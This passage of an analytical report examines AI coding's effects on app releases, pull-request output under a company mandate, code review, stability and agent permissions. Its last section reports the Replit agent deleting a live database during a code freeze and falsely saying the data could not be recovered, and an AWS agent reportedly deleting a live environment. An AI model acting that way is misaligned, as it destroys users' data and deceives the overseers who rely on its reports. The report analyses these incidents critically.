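Demirer and colleagues also checked whether more software was being released in four marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen in three of them since early 2025, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not rise.

| | New apps per month | New apps with almost no users after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 in 2023–early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026 | Up from 79% to 86% during 2025 |
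| Google Play | From 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Up slightly |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | From about 5,000 in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026 | Up from 18% to 31% during 2025 |

"Almost no users" means fewer than 10 ratings on Apple's store, 100 downloads on Google's or 10 on Chrome's. The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, which distributes desktop software, had no comparable rise in new projects.

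More recent figures from the research firm Sensor Tower show the same gap. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the number of new apps on Apple's store doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by 2%. According to Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, new apps had fallen by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. By those figures, the App Store still gained about a third fewer new apps in 2025 than in 2016.

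One explanation is that many of the new apps are poor, as the TechSpot headline *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* suggests. ("Vibecoding" means building software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the code.) AI makes it easy to publish an app, but someone still has to test it, polish it and find out what users want. That ease may also lead people to build apps that were never likely to find many users.

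But even good apps may fail to find users. People have limited time for apps, and only a few apps can appear at the top of a search page. Three months may also be too short for a useful app to become known. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Low use is therefore weak evidence of low quality, and even weaker evidence of bugs or security holes.

They argue that the rising share of apps with almost no users rules out the possibility that people are switching to new apps that suit them better. The rising share does not rule this out. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubles, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third. Some users may have found something better even though total use stayed flat.

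Marketplaces also exclude unpublished software. If the owner of the online shop has an agent build a stock-checking tool just for her, it may save her an hour a day without appearing in an app store.

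## Company records of AI use: output and code review

Companies can see who used an AI tool each month and whether a person read the resulting code, which outsiders usually can't. The most detailed records so far come from a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. They did, but people reviewed a much smaller share of the changes. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, though the records don't show whether the code became harder to maintain.

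### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Three of the researchers had also worked on the studies of Cursor and autonomous agents in open-source projects.

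The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output more, by a factor of 2.3, so new hires don't explain the rise. By the company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer also rose 2.3-fold, so the company met its target two months early.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is roughly $19 per pull request, excluding staff time. The company set no limit on this spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

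### How much of the gain came from AI

Output may also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using Cursor or Claude Code with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + a·(uses AI) + b·log(1 + AI-written lines so far).

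They estimate a at 0.11, so output rises about 12% when a developer starts using AI. They estimate b at 0.025, so doubling the number of AI-written lines a developer has accumulated raises output by about another 1.7%. At April 2026 usage levels, the two terms add up to 0.38, which gives their main estimate of a 1.46-fold gain (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46). In the model, most of the remaining rise comes from changes that affected everyone in the same months, which could include better AI models.

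The part of the gain that grows with AI use is only a correlation, since more productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster. Without that part, estimates of the average gain after adoption vary widely by method.

| Method | Estimated gain in pull requests after adoption |
|---|---|
| Adjusts once for the mandate | 42% |
| Same, leaving out developers who never adopted AI | 45% |
| Adjusts separately for every calendar month | 22% |
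| Callaway–Sant'Anna, using only developers who have not yet adopted AI for comparison | 18% (not significant) |
| Borusyak, with the same restriction | 14% (weakly significant) |

He and colleagues argue that the last two methods underestimate AI's effect, because output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026 and these methods attribute that rise to the time period rather than to AI. They may be right, but the company had few real non-users left by then. About 90% of its pull requests carried a label crediting AI, and 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had written at least one of them. Counting those 36 as users, and correcting other developers' start dates in the same way, raises the first estimate from 42% to 51%. AI very probably increased output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

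It is also unclear how much developers gained from experience. In a month-by-month analysis, their output was 1.55 times its earlier level after six months of adoption and 1.99 times after nine. But this analysis does not adjust for each calendar month, so the increase may partly reflect other changes over the same period. For someone who started in July 2025, for example, the ninth month was April 2026. The researchers tried to separate the effect of new AI models from that of experience, but a fake release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as some real releases.

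Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that experienced developers were slower with AI on large, long-established projects. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

### Did developers game the target?

He and colleagues made four checks for developers raising the count without doing more work.

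They first checked whether output jumped soon after the email, as it should have if developers were simply responding to pressure. It rose by only about 10% then, and most of the gain came after individual developers started using AI. But pressure can also build as a deadline approaches, and output rose most steeply in the last months before this deadline. Some developers may also have changed their habits in the month they adopted AI.

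The second check was whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This rules out simple splitting, but AI often writes longer code for the same job, which could hide splitting. If a feature that used to take 60 lines now takes 140, a developer can split it into two pull requests of 70 lines, each larger than the original. With separate adjustments for every calendar month, adoption raised pull requests by about 15% but changed lines by only 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

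After adjustment, pull requests rose 1.8-fold overall, 2.1-fold for new features and 2.6-fold for bug fixes. Routine maintenance rose only slightly faster than the total, which suggests that developers weren't filling the quota mainly with easy chores. However, the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title and couldn't classify a third of them. The rise in bug fixes could mean that developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

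The researchers also checked whether developers were working longer. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra days explain at most about a fifth of the total gain. The rise in evening and weekend work may still be a sign of pressure, even if it had little effect on the count.

Together, the checks are good evidence that developers did more than inflate a number, but they don't show how useful the extra code was. They also don't test whether colleagues approved changes with less scrutiny. Lenient approval can't directly explain the estimates above, which count pull requests whether or not anyone merged them, but it could raise them indirectly, because a developer who gets a quick approval can start the next task sooner.

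### Similar gains at Microsoft

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They compared weeks in which an engineer used Copilot heavily with weeks in which the same engineer didn't use it. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the heavy weeks, after adjustment for time spent in code editors and web browsers. The gain was 21% with light use and 39% with moderate use, so it levelled off beyond moderate use.

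Comparing engineers with themselves removes differences in skill, but their work may still vary from week to week. An engineer who spends one week designing a system and the next building it will probably use Copilot more in the second week and also open more pull requests. Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests for such problems. Use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Outlook and other office programs did not predict more pull requests, so the result doesn't just reflect weeks when people were enthusiastic about AI. An engineer's Copilot use also barely predicted teammates' output, which makes a shared deadline an unlikely explanation. The gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. None of the tests rules out that engineers had easier tasks in the weeks when they used Copilot heavily.

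Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use, so writing more code did not crowd out reviewing, at least within the same week. But the study did not measure how thorough the reviews were or how good the code was.

A later study found that gains can last at least a few months. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent from January to April 2026. Early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than expected, with an interval of 15% to 34%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but this difference could be due to chance. In open-source projects that adopted Cursor, by contrast, the clear gains ended after two months.

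The Microsoft engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is the extra gain from the newer agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed harm to code quality, such as added complexity. The researchers in both studies work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

### More code than people could review

At the company with the mandate, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

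Before the mandate, 89% of pull requests had at least one human review, and by the end 68% did. The share with a written comment from a person, which He and colleagues call a substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to 100 pull requests before the mandate and 310 at the end, to reflect the growth in volume.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
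| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the typical change was longer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. In those cases, the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all.

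Reviewers did not treat changes labelled as AI-written more leniently than others. These changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers became less thorough across the company's code in general.

Substantive review also became slower. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review used to take more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall time to merge came back down in 2026 only because more changes skipped substantive review. Late in the study, the company began letting its automated system approve some changes by itself.

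### Review at AI developers

Public code from the companies and research groups that build AI shows a similar but more concentrated trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured human review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026.

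In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of merged pull requests with traces of AI and 79% of those without. The gap comes from a few busy projects. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of core contributors instead of number of pull requests, both rates were 78%.

The rate was much lower for 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, their share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Judging by the monthly figures, the overall review rate fell from 76% to 68%. Without the fleet accounts, it stayed at 77%, so they explain the whole decline. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may run simple scripts that involve no AI.

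Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they left about 4.0 comments per 1,000 lines on reviewed changes outside the fleet accounts. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without traces of AI and 1.4 on changes with them. Much of the decline comes from longer pull requests. The number of comments per reviewed pull request fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1, and it was the same with or without traces of AI.

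If the extra lines are boilerplate or generated files, fewer comments per line may do no harm. Undetected AI use could also hide a difference between the two groups. These organisations may review private code more or less strictly than public code.

Oversight may be weaker elsewhere on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its sample received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. A project can therefore report that it reviews most of its AI-written code even if few people have looked at it.

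### Was the missing review necessary?

The company with the mandate saw no obvious rise in faults. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After merging an AI-labelled change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. They were also more likely to open a new feature there, because they were busier in general. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

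One explanation is that much of the earlier review did little to prevent faults. Before the mandate, reviewers already approved half of all pull requests without comment. Human reviewers may also have known which changes were safe to skip, and AI reviewers may have caught some of the mistakes that people would have found.

Meta has tried to identify code changes that don't need a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that output per developer rose 51% in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta built a system that estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, has an AI reviewer read the change, and runs automated checks. If the change passes every stage, the system can merge it without human review. The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted at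 a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

These ratios mostly show that Meta is good at picking safe changes. In Adams and colleagues' example of how the risk score works, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents, which would make them about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviews them. Meta also admits some types of automated change only after 60 days without an incident. The results support skipping human review for carefully chosen changes, but not for changes that a reviewer is too busy to read.

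AI reviewers may also be worse than people at preserving a codebase's design. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than AI agents', and that the AI suggestions they adopted tended to add more complexity.

The other explanation is that the missing review did harm that these measures can't detect. Faults that nobody notices don't get reverted. The follow-up analysis covers only fixes made by the original author within 14 days, so it would miss a colleague's repair a month later. AI-labelled pull requests were also about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts themselves, but this doesn't show how often AI-labelled changes get reverted.

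A longer study of open-source projects, *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tracked merged pull requests for 90 days and also found no general rise in reverts. Developers reverted changes by Codex about half as often as human changes and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often, while the revert rates of three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. This makes widespread undetected early failures less likely, but 90 days is too short to reveal most maintenance problems. In contrast, company data reported in *Vibe Coding* show that bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose steeply among customers of the analytics company Faros AI.

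Flat revert rates can't settle the question, because they would be expected under both explanations. He and colleagues did not measure complexity, duplication or security flaws, where slow or hidden harm would appear, and they accept that they can't rule out a decline in quality. The studies of open-source projects give some reason to expect rising complexity, and the company's AI-written changes were large and numerous. But nobody has shown that the reviews the company lost would have prevented a rise in complexity.

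The first explanation is more convincing for faults that quickly break something, and the second for security and maintainability. A company could test both within weeks by having an experienced engineer closely read a random sample of the changes it would normally merge without human review. The number of serious faults the engineer found would show what the company misses by skipping review.

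## Surveys and industry reports on pressure, review and stability

Few companies open their records to researchers, so for most of the industry the evidence on pressure comes from executives' announcements, developer surveys, and vendors' reports about their customers. This evidence leaves little doubt that some employers press developers to use AI and work faster, and that many reviewers feel the strain. Reports are less consistent on whether software breaks more often as a result.

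### Orders to use AI

In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a baseline expectation. Performance reviews would include questions about it, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. Later that year, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in an interview that he had given engineers until the end of the week to sign up for AI coding tools. He then fired some who hadn't signed up and had no good reason.

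Both orders concerned AI use rather than output. An engineer could comply with Armstrong's by opening an account, which doesn't affect code quality. Output targets threaten quality more, and the order to double merged pull requests is not the only example. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week, and some thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews. Another complained that leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and forget that someone has to review the result.

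In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), an annual survey by a research group at Google, one developer says that stakeholders expect more features sooner because of AI and that leadership has set a hard deadline. DORA found no relationship between AI use and burnout. It suggests that some organisations raise their expectations when AI seems to free up time, so the workload feels no lighter.

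These accounts show that the pressure exists, but not how many employers set output targets. *At What Cost?* (2026) asserts that organisations adopting AI have begun to raise expectations while cutting staff, but doesn't estimate how many.

### The productivity pressure paradox

A mandate can also be counterproductive. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that heavily promoted AI. They matched the developers into 27 pairs with the same manager, role, seniority and main programming language, but one member of each pair used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over two months in spring 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user in each pair first, then asked the frequent user about the same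 obstacles.

Frequent users tended to treat the tool as a collaborator, experiment with it and persist when it failed, while infrequent users more often saw it as just another feature and soon gave up. Experimenting takes time, and developers whose managers had raised expectations without offering support often had no time to learn the skills that would have made them faster. Miller and colleagues call this the productivity pressure paradox.

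Suppose a developer needs 20 hours of practice before AI saves her four hours a week. She would recover that time in five weeks. But if her manager raises her target by 10% today, she needs about four extra hours a week, and the practice is the easiest thing to drop.

Miller and colleagues recommend investing in support, such as demonstrating AI on a team's own tasks. The foreword to DORA's report gives the example of Booking.com, where developers had taken up AI tools unevenly. After training, some submitted up to 30% more changes for merging, though this is a success story without a comparison group.

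The paradox is plausible, but the interviews can't show how much output is lost to it. Miller and colleagues measured days of use, and some infrequent users may have been right to abandon a tool that didn't suit their code. The developers in METR's 2025 trial didn't clearly get faster with practice, so practice may not always bring quick gains. Pressure doesn't always backfire. For example, the company with the doubling mandate met its target, but it had allowed a year and set no limit on AI spending.

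### Faster work and more valuable work

Managers who base targets on how much faster people feel they work with AI will probably set them too high. In February–April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, defined as what they, their team or their leaders would find valuable. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

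The gap arises because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a developer used to spend a 40-hour week on important work. With AI, she finishes the same work in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of her old work, her output is worth only 1.5 times as much as before. If her manager tripled her target for important work, she would fall a third short even if she stopped building dashboards.

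The value figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other participants came from its staff's professional networks. METR's employees, who knew that developers in its earlier trial had overestimated their gains, reported the smallest increases of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. This definition of value also doesn't account for faults nobody has noticed, so the online shop's leaky order page would count in full.

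Surveys show different trends in how much AI helps developers. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Atlassian sells software for managing development work. The surveys had different respondents and questions. Developers may also find it harder each year to imagine doing their job without AI.

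### What reviewers report

Reviewers can more reliably notice a growing queue than estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at the company where they had done their interviews. Some of the developers answered questions about problems in code review and how these had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived. The table omits people who reported no change.

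| Reviewers' experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
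| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |

The top three rows agree well with the records of the company that ordered its engineers to double their output. Pull requests there grew longer and reviews became less thorough. Newman and colleagues also found that 56% of reviewers had more trouble keeping up than before AI, while 22% had less.

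But descriptions were more often adequate, and 78% of respondents who answered questions about using AI for review said it had made their reviews better. Even so, people who used AI to review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

In the survey, reviewers reported no significant change in how often a pull request they had wanted to review was merged without them, but records from the company with the mandate show a clear fall in the share of pull requests that a person reviewed. The two sources cover different companies, and reviewers may not have wanted to see many of the changes they missed, or may not have known about them. Some interviewees said they usually noticed such merges only in hindsight.

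The interviews were more negative than the survey. Interviewees complained, for example, that the same mistakes kept coming back, while survey respondents said this happened less often than before. Newman and colleagues recruited most of the interviewees from the people with the heaviest review loads, which probably explains much of the difference. The survey itself may overrepresent people with strong feelings about review, since only 9% of those invited gave usable answers.

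In open-source projects, strangers can submit AI-written changes they barely understand. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but wanted contributors to explain the change, test it beyond the automatic checks, and answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. When contributors don't do this work, reviewers have to. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies of project records that suggest the same burden. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. In 294 repositories, Afroz and colleagues found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than expected without AI, so the many weak submissions may be hurting newcomers' chances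 of having their work accepted.

### DORA's surveys of stability

DORA studies what happens after code is merged. It measures instability by the share of deployments (new versions put into use) that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. Its throughput measure combines how often teams deploy, how quickly a change reaches users and how quickly teams recover from a failed deployment.

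In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. That survey had 3,000 respondents, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000, people who used AI more reported both higher throughput and higher instability. DORA suggests that teams have learned to work faster with AI but their testing and release systems haven't caught up. It reported the 2025 effects in different units, so it is unclear from the two surveys whether the instability effect grew or shrank.

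DORA's 2025 measure of AI adoption combined people's reliance on AI, how often they used it and their trust in its output. People who trust AI will tend to think well of the code it helped write, so DORA's finding that AI adoption goes with better code quality partly reflects how adoption was measured. The finding on instability is more convincing because it runs against that bias. But it is still a correlation, and a team already under pressure to ship might both use more AI and have more failures.

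DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where AI use was higher. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the idea, which some people argue for, that failures matter less when AI helps teams fix them quickly.

In the 2025 survey, 59% of developers said AI had improved their code quality and 10% said it had made it worse. These favourable views are hard to reconcile with the rise in complexity in open-source projects, unless developers judge quality mainly by whether the code runs. One developer told DORA that code "either works or it doesn't". The shop's duplicated discount calculation would meet that standard. Many respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI output that was easy to verify, but maintainability and security are not easy to verify.

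These results are also getting old. In mid-2025, 61% of DORA's respondents had never let an agent work in the background without direct oversight. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) reuses the 2025 results and adds a return-on-investment calculator. Its example uses assumptions rather than survey findings. A company's deployments rise from 50 to 56 a year, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the annual cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million.

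The same example company earns almost $1 million from the six extra features. On those numbers it should accept the extra failures, because the calculation includes the company's losses but not its customers' wasted hours.

### Vendors' figures on outages and bugs

Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders, and 81% said they had experienced a production incident or service outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The article's headline, *AI code causes real world production outages*, is stronger than the finding, which includes incidents that caused no outage and relies on leaders' views of what AI had contributed. The respondents all worked at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software, so they don't represent companies in general.

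A high figure would be likely even if AI-written code were as reliable as human code. Suppose a company has five incidents in six months, each caused by one change, and AI helped write 30% of its changes. The chance that at least one incident involves AI is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. To show that AI raises the risk, Undo would need to compare incidents per change with and without AI.

Undo's other results are more in line with independent evidence. Seventy-nine percent of the leaders said releases were no faster than before AI, which fits the small gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. That would be worrying if true, but leaders are poorly placed to judge how well their teams understand the code.

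Faros AI, which sells analytics software to engineering organisations, uses its customers' records instead of opinions. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that with AI, completed tasks rose 21% and merged pull requests rose 98%, but delivery by whole organisations did not improve. Other writers sometimes attribute these numbers to DORA. The same set of figures includes a 9% rise in bugs per developer. With 98% more pull requests, that would mean about 45% fewer bugs per pull request.

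Faros AI's later data shows steep rises in bugs and incidents, while revert rates stayed flat at the company with the mandate. Both findings could be accurate, because teams often respond to an incident with a new fix instead of a revert. Faros AI's customers are not a random sample, and Faros AI benefits when managers worry about AI's effect on their software.

The newest vendor data suggest that teams are adapting. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarises more than 22 million automated build and test runs on CircleCI's commercial service in August 2026. Earlier in the year, AI-written changes had been overwhelming these systems, and the success rate for builds of the main code had reached a five-year low. That rate has since recovered, and developers repair broken builds sooner, though a passing build can still contain defects that its tests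 miss. Most teams still aren't shipping any faster, although activity on unmerged branches has risen by 40% since the first quarter.

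## Autonomous agents at work: permissions, incidents and large rewrites

An agent with access to live systems can do damage before anyone sees its work, whereas code it writes on a branch reaches customers only after someone merges it. Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience, though the usage data don't establish why. In the clearest incidents, an agent or an engineer had access to a live system without a second check. Agents have also rewritten two very large programs in weeks, with experts directing them and an old version to compare against.

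### How much freedom users give agents

Claude Code originally asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops, and it typically lasts about 45 seconds. But Anthropic's study found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

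One explanation is that users learn from experience to trust the agent, so they stop approving each step and instead watch it and intervene when something looks wrong. The interruptions fit this explanation, because someone who had stopped paying attention would rarely interrupt. However, an agent that doesn't stop to ask can also go further wrong before its user notices, so users may interrupt more without watching more closely.

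The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* interprets this as trust building gradually, but acknowledges that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit themselves. Selection also affects the approval data, which cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start.

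Fatigue could produce the same steady rise. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week using it. People who click "approve" for hours can stop reading what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company then made auto mode the default on most plans, replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

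The 97% figure is weak evidence of fatigue. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them, almost the same share as a user who approves everything. The share of harmful requests that people refuse would be more useful. Anthropic also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. This is plausible, since an automated check doesn't get tired, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product.

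The third explanation is haste. Anthropic found that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused all of that gain, because busy teams may be more likely to turn it on. Still, a developer with an output target has a reason to stop the permission requests whether or not she trusts the agent.

A developer can safely let an agent work without permission requests by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that a sandbox takes work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. Turning off all permission requests is unsafe in most situations, according to Anthropic, but it takes only one setting, so a developer facing a deadline has a reason to choose it. The usage data don't record deadlines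 or targets, but a company that sets a target for AI use could compare its developers' approval settings before and after announcing it.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it and hosts the result. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing.

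The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent was working on the development version of the application, but it could also write to the live version's database. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

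Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". Two days after Lemkin's post about the deletion, the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases. It also improved its rollback system and, according to NDTV, began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

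Separating the two databases is an old precaution. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin recalled that the first rule his technology chief taught him was never to touch the production database. Replit sold the agent without this protection, then started adding it over a weekend. The company seems to have chosen to sell the product first and fix it later, though it may simply have overlooked the danger. Lemkin was running his own experiment, so an employer's output target doesn't explain the loss.

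### Disputed outages at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's Kiro agent work on a problem in a live system. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that this caused a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Gizmodo adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer working with it had broader permissions. A senior Amazon employee quoted by The Stack said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention.

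Amazon confirms the interruption but blames a misconfigured role, which gave someone more access than intended. It says the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, and only in one of 39 regions. No customers enquired about it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

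Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. In both accounts, the change went ahead without an adequate check. They differ mainly on whether to blame the agent or the permissions. A person with the same access could have deleted the system, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer might have been much less likely to try, in which case the agent added to the risk.

The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

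In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for an internal meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, the executive in charge wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems.

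Amazon says the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies the report in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) that it introduced a new approval rule. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

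The internal document is good evidence that some people at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but not that they were right. The deletion might have corrected an error or hidden something embarrassing. Amazon's denial is narrower than it sounds. Amazon calls the cause of the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI", yet describes an engineer acting on an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame something other than AI.

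| Event | Agent's error | Missing limit or check | Ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted live data during a freeze, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible | An agent in development could write to the live database | None reported |
| AWS, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted a live system to fix a problem | The role allowed too much, and nobody else had to approve the change | The misconfigured role |
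| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 (one incident) | Gave inaccurate advice | The company's systems let one team's mistake spread too far | An outdated wiki, and an engineer who relied on it |
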